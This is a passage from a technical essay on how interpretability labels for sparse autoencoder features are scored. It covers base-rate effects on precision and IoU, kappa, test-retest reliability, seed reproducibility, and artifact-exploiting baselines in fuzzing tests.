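precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to explain why precision drops sharply for rare events even when accuracy and recall are high. Here, p is 0.5 in the balanced sample and 0.001 in the million tokens.

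If the label wrongly covers 2% of non-firing tokens instead of 0.09%, it produces 19,980 false positives, and precision and IoU both fall to about 0.04. Balanced accuracy falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. The researcher may not see even that difference, because a sample of 50 non-firing tokens has a 36% chance of containing no false positives (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36).

The table keeps recall at 0.9 and the false-positive rate at 2%, so balanced accuracy is 0.94 in every row.

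| Feature fires on | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1 token in 100 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

Scoring whole texts, as detection does, reduces the problem. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and those tokens are scattered at random, it will fire in about 3% of 32-token passages. A label that wrongly covers 2% of the other passages then has a precision of about 0.59. But a feature that fires on one token in 50,000 appears in only 0.06% of such passages, and precision falls to 0.03.

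### How many negatives are enough?

If a label has a false-positive rate of f, the probability that n random non-firing tokens contain no false positives is (1 − f)ⁿ. When a researcher finds none, the 95% upper limit on f is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and it works well when n is above about 30.

With no errors on fifty negatives, the upper limit on the false positive rate is therefore 6%. At that rate, the label in the example would have a precision of only 0.015.

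Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is free of a suspected harm, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for it and how many patients they followed. Biologists looking for markers of liver cancer had a similar problem with RNA sequences that seemed to be absent from healthy tissue. A small healthy sample will probably miss a rare sequence even if healthy tissue sometimes contains it. When *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applied the 3/n limit, the number of candidates whose absence had real support fell from 981 to 8 under one criterion.

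The rule also gives the number of negatives a researcher needs. With a recall of 0.9 and a base rate of one in 1,000, precision is at least 0.5 only if the false-positive rate is at most 0.09%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,330 random negatives with no errors. Showing a precision of at least 0.9 takes about 30,000. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, even a precision of 0.5 takes about 33,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume no errors turn up. Even a label whose true precision is 0.9 would produce at least one false positive among 3,330 negatives about 28% of the time.

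EleutherAI reaches the same conclusion without doing the calculation. It calls randomly sampled counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" and expects the problem to worsen as features become sparser and more specific.

### Chance agreement and the ceiling on IoU

IoU does respond to false positives in rare features, but its scale depends on how common the unit and the label are. Suppose a unit fires on a share p of inputs and a label covers a share q, with no connection between them. Both are present on a share pq, and at least one is present on p + q − pq. The IoU expected by chance is therefore

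chance IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

There is also a ceiling. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shares, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

highest possible IoU = smaller of p and q / larger of p and q

If the unit and the label are each present on half of the inputs, chance gives an IoU of 0.33. If each is present on one input in 1,000, chance gives 0.0005. An IoU of 0.3 is therefore slightly worse than chance for the common unit and about 600 times chance for the rare one. Calling every unit above a single cutoff "interpretable" applies very different standards to common and rare units.

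Chance overlap may explain why one unit had an IoU of 0.586 even though Mu and Andreas found it unclear. Its formula required a noun in the first sentence. If, for example, the unit fired on 60% of sentence pairs and the formula was true of 90%, their IoU would be about 0.56 even if they were unrelated.

The ceiling matters most when the firing threshold is high. Suppose a label matches a unit perfectly at a low threshold, and the researcher raises the threshold until the unit fires a tenth as often. The label's IoU can then be at most 0.1, although neither the network nor the label has changed. In the million-token example, the label covers 1.8 times as many tokens as the feature fires on, so its IoU can be at most 0.56. Its actual IoU of 0.47 is close to that ceiling. IoU figures would be easier to interpret if papers reported p and q next to them.

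### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance agreement between two raters. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that two unconnected raters would reach with the same numbers of yes and no answers, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the million-token example, A is the accuracy, 0.999. C is the probability that both lists contain a yes plus the probability that both contain a no:

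C = 0.001 × 0.0018 + 0.999 × 0.9982 = 0.9972

This gives a kappa of 0.0018 / 0.0028, or about 0.64. The label that applies to nothing also has an accuracy of 0.999, but its kappa is 0.

For a rare feature, kappa is almost the same as the label's F1. The inputs where the feature is present and the inputs where an unrelated label applies hardly ever overlap, so there is little chance overlap to correct for. The correction matters more for common features. If a feature and an unrelated label are each present on half of the inputs, F1 is 0.5 and kappa is 0.

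Kappa has a well-known problem: it can be low for very rare or very common conditions even when agreement is high. Take a label with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the unit fires on half of the inputs, kappa is 0.88. If it fires on one in 1,000, kappa is 0.08, even though the label and the unit agree on 98% of the inputs. Such a drop seems unfair when comparing two doctors, since neither has become less careful. It is more reasonable for a label, because about 96% of the inputs that the label covers are false positives. But a cutoff such as 0.6, taken from studies of common conditions, would be very strict for a rare feature.

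Kappa doesn't correct for an artificial mix of inputs either. On a sample of 50 firing and 50 non-firing tokens, the label from the million-token example gets a kappa of about 0.90 instead of 0.64.

### Scores that stop responding

Oikarinen and colleagues tested simulated units with firing rates ranging from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. For each rate, they ran the extra labels test 1,000 times on 500,000 inputs. This test doubles the number of inputs a label covers. The table shows how far some of the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

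| Unit fires on | IoU | Correlation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 in 2 | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.493 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.500 | 0.148 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.147 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.497 | 0.146 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

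For units that fire on at least a tenth of inputs, adding extra labels detectably changes every measure except recall. For rarer units, many of these changes shrink towards zero, because doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy only by the firing rate and balanced accuracy by about half of it. The same doubling always halves IoU, however rare the unit is.

For rare features, a different set of measures barely falls when a label is too narrow. When a perfect label lost half of its inputs, accuracy fell by only half the firing rate. The *mean activation difference*, which compares a unit's average activation where the label applies with its average elsewhere, fell by 0.22 for the most common units but by 0.0003 for units firing on one input in 1,000.

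Oikarinen and colleagues require a score to drop by at least 0.001, a minimum that could be called arbitrary. A smaller minimum would let more measures pass, but only until someone tested a rarer unit. No fixed minimum works for accuracy at every firing rate, whereas F1 always falls by a third in the extra labels test.

### What happens when half of the sample is top activations

Correlation works well for rare units on a uniform sample but not on a top-and-random one. In the experiment above, the top-and-random sample consisted of 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most and 25 chosen at random. The spoiled label's errors were all on inputs where the unit did not fire, so they could appear only in the random half.

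If the extra labels cover 1% of inputs, the probability that 25 random inputs include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. The score fell noticeably in 22.6% of the runs. At a firing rate of 10%, the calculation gives 93% and the experiment 92.8%. At 0.1%, the figures are 2.5% and 2.7%. The test's success therefore depended almost entirely on whether the random half contained an error.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* about the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues scored each label on five top-activating texts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the tokens the label covers are "2001", its precision is only 0.50. But if 1% of texts contain "2001", there is about a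 95% chance that none of the five random texts will, and the label can then get a perfect score.

They then tested for false positives more directly. For each of 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label. They put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. For example, one neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Precision averaged 0.64. To measure recall, they collected text on which each neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. Recall averaged 0.50.

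A sample of the inputs that a label covers estimates its precision directly, without needing thousands of negatives. In the million-token example, 100 tokens drawn at random from the 1,800 that the label covers would give its precision to within about 0.1. But someone has to find those 1,800 tokens first. Huang and colleagues had a language model write the inputs instead, which takes less work, but the precision they measured applies to the words and sentences the model produced. The same label might have higher or lower precision on ordinary text.

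### When a balanced test is good enough

Researchers use balanced and top-heavy samples, despite how much they hide, partly because random text contains too few firing inputs. Atkinson and Feucht say this was the main difficulty Bills and colleagues had in scoring labels on random inputs. Researchers also use them to save money. Paulo and colleagues describe oversampling the top activations as a cheap way to reduce variance, since simulating hundreds of texts per feature would be expensive. Their own detection test costs $588 for 100,000 features with 100 texts each. Using 3,330 negatives per feature would raise that to roughly $20,000, and using 30,000 would raise it to about $177,000. A large laboratory could afford $20,000, so cost alone is a better defence for simulation than for detection.

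Judges' mistakes are a more serious difficulty. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that paid raters misjudged whether a concept was present in about 13% of cases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures contain lizards. A rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark nearly 13,000 others. The same problem arises with language models. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of the tokens that don't fit a label, a perfect label for a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 will appear to have a precision of 0.05. Low precision on natural text may therefore result from the judge's errors, and using more random text will not fix it.

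Their remedy follows Meehl and Rosen's advice to take the base rate into account. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the raters' votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, three yes votes out of three raise the probability to only 75%. This method reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings.

Weighting each item in a balanced sample by the number of items it represents removes the bias but leaves the estimate very unstable. In a sample of 50 firing and 50 non-firing tokens from the million, each firing token represents 20 tokens and each non-firing one represents 19,980, so a single false positive lowers the estimated precision from 1.00 to 0.04. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore also changed how they chose the pictures. They used SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to guess cheaply where each concept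 was present. They showed raters more of the pictures where this guess and the neuron's activation suggested a large contribution to the correlation, then weighted the answers to undo the oversampling. This method needed about 30 times fewer pictures than uniform sampling for a similar error. Choosing pictures by activation alone also improved on uniform sampling, but by less. They estimate that both changes together cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720.

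The other defence of balanced tests is that they rank features fairly. Precision and IoU on natural text depend on the base rate, so comparing features on these scores mixes label quality with feature rarity. Balanced accuracy is calculated from recall and the false-positive rate, and neither formula includes the base rate.

This defence works when researchers compare several labels for the same feature on the same texts, because the feature's rarity is then constant. A sample of 50 is usually enough to detect a label that is wrong on a fifth of the negatives. For this reason, a balanced test suits Paulo and colleagues' comparison of ways to choose examples for the labelling model. The defence is weaker when the labels are already good, because raising the false-positive rate from 0.09% to 2% lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.01, about half the standard error for a single label in a sample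 of that size.

Balanced accuracy is even weaker evidence when comparing features. Suppose two labels each cover all the tokens on which their feature fires, plus an equal number on which it doesn't. If one feature fires on a tenth of tokens, its label has a balanced accuracy of 0.944. If the other fires on one in 1,000, its label gets 0.9995. The same relative mistake lowers the score less when the feature is rarer. Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features get higher scores. If a similar number of features are active at once, features in a larger autoencoder are rarer on average, so some of that advantage might come from rarity instead of better labels. Comparing features with similar firing rates would show how much.

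A fixed cutoff has similar problems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as plain accuracy and keeps only features that score above 0.7 when it analyses the words in their labels. On a balanced set, a label that covers 40% of the firing texts and no others scores exactly 0.7, as does a label that covers all of the firing texts and 60% of the others. If the feature appears in one text in 1,000, the narrow label has a precision of 1 and the broad label about 0.0017. This may be acceptable for a rough filter against bad labels, which is how the study uses the cutoff, but not for choosing features to monitor.

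The rarest features may get no score, because even a balanced test needs enough texts that activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) leaves out features with fewer than 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, and features that often stop firing when their example texts are shortened. Together these rules excluded 51% of features in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 79% in those with about a million. The study acknowledges that this may bias its results towards simpler features. An average score for a large autoencoder can therefore describe only a minority of its features, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing.

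## Would the same feature get the same score again?

Suppose a feature's label gets a detection score of 0.70. Another researcher could repeat the test with new texts, use a different language model to write the label, or retrain the autoencoder that produced the feature. If the score then drops to 0.55, the original score reflected the particular test at least as much as the feature.

### True scores and errors

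Psychologists describe this problem with the *true-score model*, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. It splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

The true score T is the average over endless repetitions of the test, and the error E is whatever one repetition happens to add or subtract. If errors are unrelated to true scores, their variances add up. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

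reliability = var(T) / [var(T) + var(E)]

"True" here means only repeatable, so a true score can still be wrong, just as a body-fat scale can be off by the same five points every time.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates reliability from repeated scores. In its simplest form, with k scores for each feature, it is

ICC = (B − W) / [B + (k − 1)W]

W is the variance among each feature's own scores, averaged over features, and B is k times the variance of the features' average scores. If the scores repeat exactly, W is 0 and the ICC is 1. If they are pure noise, B and W are about equal and the ICC is near 0, sometimes slightly below it. The ICC also depends on which features are in the study, because the same amount of error gives a lower ICC when the features' true scores are close together.

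Unreliability limits what a score can predict. Let Y be some outcome, such as how much the model's output changes when someone removes the feature. If the errors in X have nothing to do with Y, only T contributes to the correlation, and

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Since corr(T, Y) is at most 1, a score with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate with anything at more than 0.5. Psychologists call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Errors in measuring Y shrink the correlation further, by a factor of the square root of Y's reliability. If X and Y share errors, for instance because the same judge produced both from the same texts, the observed correlation can exceed this limit, but part of it is only shared error.

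### Repeating the score in four ways

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured these reliabilities for autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the roughly fifty times larger Apertus-8B. The target was about 250 features per experiment. Google's Gemini Flash normally wrote each label from ten strongly activating texts of 32 tokens, and it always served as the judge.

The researchers computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, and a fourth called *purity*. For purity, the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the clear examples activate the feature more strongly than the other texts do. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

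- *Corpus*: they took the texts from the Pile (a large mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- *Draw*: they picked ten of the feature's 100 most activating texts at random, five times over, and got a new label each time.
- *Explainer*: GPT-4o-mini wrote the label instead of Gemini Flash.
- *Paraphrase*: they reworded the label three times and kept the test texts the same.

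The table gives the ICC for each change. By a common convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

| Change | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
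| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores depend heavily on the texts and barely on the wording of the label. One Pythia feature got the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of its five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so a change of label cannot explain the difference.

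Small tests explain much of the trouble with detection. Each test had ten firing and ten non-firing texts, so a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05, almost as much as the standard deviation across all the Pythia features (about 0.06). Fuzzing's averages lay between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so there were few real differences between features for a second test to reproduce. Its poor ICC may reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

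In simulation, five random draws should give nearly the same average score over some 240 features, but on Pythia the averages ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. The draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus. Something besides chance must have differed between them. For example, a fixed random seed could have picked texts of the same ranks for every feature. These differences in average lower the ICC, but a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing them would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia only to about 0.1.

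The researchers never changed the judge, so the study also leaves out that source of error. Language models can be inconsistent judges, and in a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, a score that relied on one failed a simple retest.

### How much averaging helps

Detection scores on Pythia have an ICC of 0.178 under a new draw, so a single score cannot correlate with any outcome at more than √0.178, or 0.42, unless the two share errors. If these scores had a correlation of 0.30 with some effect on the model, the correlation for the true scores would be 0.30 / 0.42, or about 0.71. A weak correlation with an unreliable score is therefore poor evidence against a strong relation.

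Averaging several repetitions helps, because independent errors partly cancel. In 1910, Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula for the reliability of an average of k scores:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For ten draws, this gives a reliability of 1.78 / 2.602, or 0.68, and the limit on correlations rises to 0.83. A reliability of 0.5 would take five draws, 0.75 would take 14, and 0.9 would take 42. On Apertus, where the ICC is 0.071, ten draws would give a reliability of only 0.43.

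The average over ten draws measures how well this procedure describes the feature. It doesn't grade any particular label, because each draw produced a new one. Grading one label requires keeping it fixed and redrawing only the test texts. The formula also assumes independent errors, but ten draws of ten texts from a pool of 100 would reuse some texts.

A single longer test can replace repeated short ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 firing and 100 non-firing texts for each feature. With that many, the choice of texts adds an error with a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. The middle half of their features scored between 0.62 and 0.80, a much wider spread. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and sampling is the only source of error, reliability would be above 0.9. That estimate leaves out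 errors from rewriting the label or changing the judge, but it suggests that the ICC of 0.178 results from using only 20 texts rather than from a general limit of detection scoring.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the choices above mattered more than the type of autoencoder. The paper compared three types and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from type, corpus, draw, explainer and paraphrase. Type accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. The draw accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores, and the corpus for 46% to 60% of the variance in detection scores. These shares add up to 100% but leave out differences between features, so they measure only how large each of the five sources is relative to the others.

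Autoencoders can still be compared. A careful study would use the same corpus and explainer for both types and average over hundreds of features, which would remove most of the random error but not an error that affects all features at once. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three types, a much smaller range than across the five draws. The largest difference between two types shrank from 0.44 standard deviations on simulation to 0.01 on fuzzing. A difference between types should appear consistently over several draws before anyone attributes it to the design.

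Averages can also be stable while individual scores change. Average detection on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. The researchers compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws using *Jaccard overlap*, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For detection on Pythia, the overlap was 2.1 times what chance would give, or about one shared feature between two lists of ten. For simulation, the overlap was slightly below chance. When only the wording of the label changed, about nine of the top ten detection features stayed the same.

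People who use autoencoders often need particular features, for example to monitor or steer a model, and would naturally start from the top of such a list. The researchers recommend first repeating the evaluation with several random draws. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice what chance would produce, as a warning. They also recommend reporting the corpus, how the texts were chosen, the number of draws and the explainer.

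Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found a similar problem in another kind of explanation. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. Researchers grade these maps by changing the marked pixels and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. Tomsett and colleagues took their checks from psychological testing, on the principle that "a valid metric *must* be reliable". They treated each of 10,000 test images as a rater and checked whether four saliency methods and a simple edge detector ranked in the same order from image to image.

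They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, although researchers often want at least 0.65. It fell to 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector, which ignores the network but was ranked more consistently than the real methods. It fell from 0.48 to 0.22 when they replaced the pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. They tested one small network and present the result as a warning about what can happen, not as a general finding.

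### When a different score is the right answer

Disagreement between images may be real, since a saliency method could work well for frogs and badly for ships. Scores may also differ between corpora because a feature is specialised, so that its label fits one kind of text and not another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, one Pythia feature scored 0.81 on simulation with texts from the Pile, where its label was about products, services and technical processes. On Wikipedia, its label was about disclosures and directives, and it scored 0.44. Each score could be right for its own corpus.

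The researchers reply that reliability stayed poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, so specialisation should not matter much. They publish little evidence for this pair. They report no separate ICC, and the overlap they cite for the top simulation features, 0.68 times chance, is also their average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia. The five draws are better evidence, because all of them used the Pile and the scores still changed.

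Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus. They gave BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, sentences from four sources and read the ten from each source that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking out or handing over objects.

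Two annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The annotators mostly agreed with each other, so checking within only one source would have made the labels look reliable.

Random directions in BERT's activations showed patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three reasons. Each source covers only a small part of the possible sentences, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which source a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators reported patterns far more often than others.

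The study looked only at top activations, at one number per neuron for each sentence, and mainly at the final layer, so it doesn't show that every kind of unit behaves this way. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next word should be more consistent. The texts that activated those neurons most came from at least two parts of the Pile. This supports the argument only weakly, because two sources are few and a neuron could follow a different pattern in each. A score from a single corpus is therefore weak evidence that an explanation generalises.

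### Error bars for labels

Even within one corpus, a sample may be too small to pick the right label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score can be from its value on unlimited data. Suppose a researcher tries M candidate labels on n independently sampled inputs. With probability 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

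r = √[ln(2M/δ) / (2n)]

of its real value. Trying more candidates widens the margin. The label that scores best in the sample is then at most 2r worse than the best candidate.

For IoU the same formula holds, except that n counts only the inputs where the unit fires or the label applies. The earlier million-token example has 1,900 such tokens. With 1,000 candidate labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(10.6 / 3,800), or about 0.05, so the measured IoU of 0.47 would be fairly precise. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 19 of them, and the margin would be 0.53, too wide to be useful. Real margins are wider still because neighbouring tokens are related.

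Accuracy has the narrowest margin of the measures that Yan and colleagues compared, because all n inputs count toward it, but it is also one of the least informative measures for a rare feature. The margin for AUC depends on how common the concept is. If the concept appears in one input in 1,000, the margin is about 32 times as wide as for accuracy.

The formula requires a list of candidate labels chosen without looking at the test inputs. Network Dissection meets this condition. A language model that writes a label after reading the test texts does not meet it, unless the researcher scores the label on separate data. The formula also assumes that the inputs are an independent sample of ordinary text, which top-and-random samples are not.

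Yan and colleagues also propose reporting several possible labels instead of one. They resample the pictures with replacement 100 times (the *bootstrap*) and run the labelling method on each new sample. They then list the labels, starting with the most frequent, until the list covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. A short list means that the choice of pictures hardly affects the label. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on pictures and captions. CLIP-Dissect's labels included abstract words such as "fostering".

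They prove a minimum probability that the list contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin, which may not be true of a unit with no simple description. It also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same pictures. Resampling also cannot show whether a label depends on the corpus. A hundred resamples of the Quora questions would probably all have suggested that neuron 221 was about songs.

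### Does retraining return the same features?

These checks all keep the feature fixed. But an autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched features between the two autoencoders by comparing two lists of weights for each feature, one that determines when the feature activates and one that gives its direction in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

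By this standard, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained for Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Larger autoencoders overlapped less. An older type that penalises total activity overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which allows a fixed number of active features.

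Shared features had better detection scores on average, but some unmatched features also scored well. One, with a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. The high score was evidence that the label fitted the feature, but another training run would probably not have produced that feature.

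How much this matters depends on why features fail to reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each feature would reappear with a new seed. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. Stable features also had higher detection scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone, since the labels of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capital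 letters or punctuation.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activations in every run, so they were not simply noise. But each run divided that region differently, which can happen without any of them being wrong. A label for one of these features therefore partly describes how its run divided the region.

The share of features that recur also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared feature. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For an older type of autoencoder, the share rose from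 28% to 47%.

The average explanation scores showed no such trend. In several settings, the autoencoders trained on less data scored higher, even though few of their features matched the reference. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking reproducibility directly in any study of individual features. For a feature someone plans to monitor, that would mean retraining the autoencoder with a few other seeds and looking for a close match before relying on the label.

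## Can a high score be earned without reading the explanation?

A score can be repeatable and still have little to do with the label. Every test needs items with the answer "no", and the program that makes them may leave patterns that give away the answer. For example, if the non-firing texts in a fuzzing test have more marked words than the firing texts, anyone can pass by counting the marks, without reading the label. An *explanation-free rule* deliberately answers from such patterns alone, ignoring both the label and the words of the text. If such a rule can match a language model's score, that score is hard to interpret.

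### Benchmarks with half of the question removed

Researchers studying language understanding ran into this problem first. In *natural language inference*, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly classified 67% of the items in SNLI, a large benchmark, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34%.

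The people who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The writer created a contradiction by saying she was *not* taking money for them, and an open case by saying she was selling them to help provide for her family. Across the benchmark, negation often signals a contradiction and a stated purpose an open case.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues repeated the exercise on ten benchmarks in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always giving the most common answer. On one of those six, it scored 87%, above the best published result of 81%. They recommended reporting this baseline in future work on such benchmarks.

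A high partial-input baseline doesn't prove that models given the full input rely only on shortcuts. The best model Gururangan and colleagues tested got 93% on the items their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly and 73% on the rest, so it relied partly on shortcuts. Success on partial inputs can also reflect real skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that language models given only the answer choices sometimes work out the missing question and then solve it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed exam items, therefore distinguishes items with shortcuts from items that models can answer correctly without the question. Language models were slightly less accurate on items with shortcuts, but much more accurate on items they could answer from the choices alone. An explanation-free rule can't succeed through this kind of skill,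 because it reads no text.

Some interpretability methods pass a model's activations to a second language model, which then answers questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a common test of these methods, with questions such as which currency a country uses, but gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.64 from the text and also 0.64 from the activations, using the better of two methods. With a model from Mistral, it was 0.68 from the text and 0.61 from the activations. Good results on this test therefore don't show that a method revealed anything about the activations.

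### Counting the marks

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took test items from four public sources and applied rules that ignore the explanation. Three of the sources contained traces the rules could use. The largest set of items came from Neuronpedia, which stores fuzzing test results for an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Each test has about 25 short texts. The feature fires on most of them, and the judge should accept the marks in those texts.

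On a firing text, Neuronpedia's program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. A non-firing text has no activations, so the program marks random tokens instead. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per firing text, rounded up. That average includes weak tokens below the 30% threshold, so non-firing texts get more marks on average (3.6) than firing texts (1.9). In one test of feature 24047, every firing text has one mark and every non-firing text has two, so counting the marks is enough to classify all 25 texts correctly without reading the explanation.

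Chen's counting rule accepts a text unless it has exactly n marks. In 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally took the tests.

The comparison favours the rule, because Chen gave it n, which the program had calculated from the activations. Chen therefore also tried two rules that work without n. One accepts a text if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the same test, and the other accepts a text if its marks form one unbroken stretch. Chen devised both after seeing the first results, then tested them unchanged on 500 new features in a preregistered analysis.

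| Balanced accuracy | First 500 GPT-2 features | 500 new GPT-2 features | 12 Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule, given n | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the largest count | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language models | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

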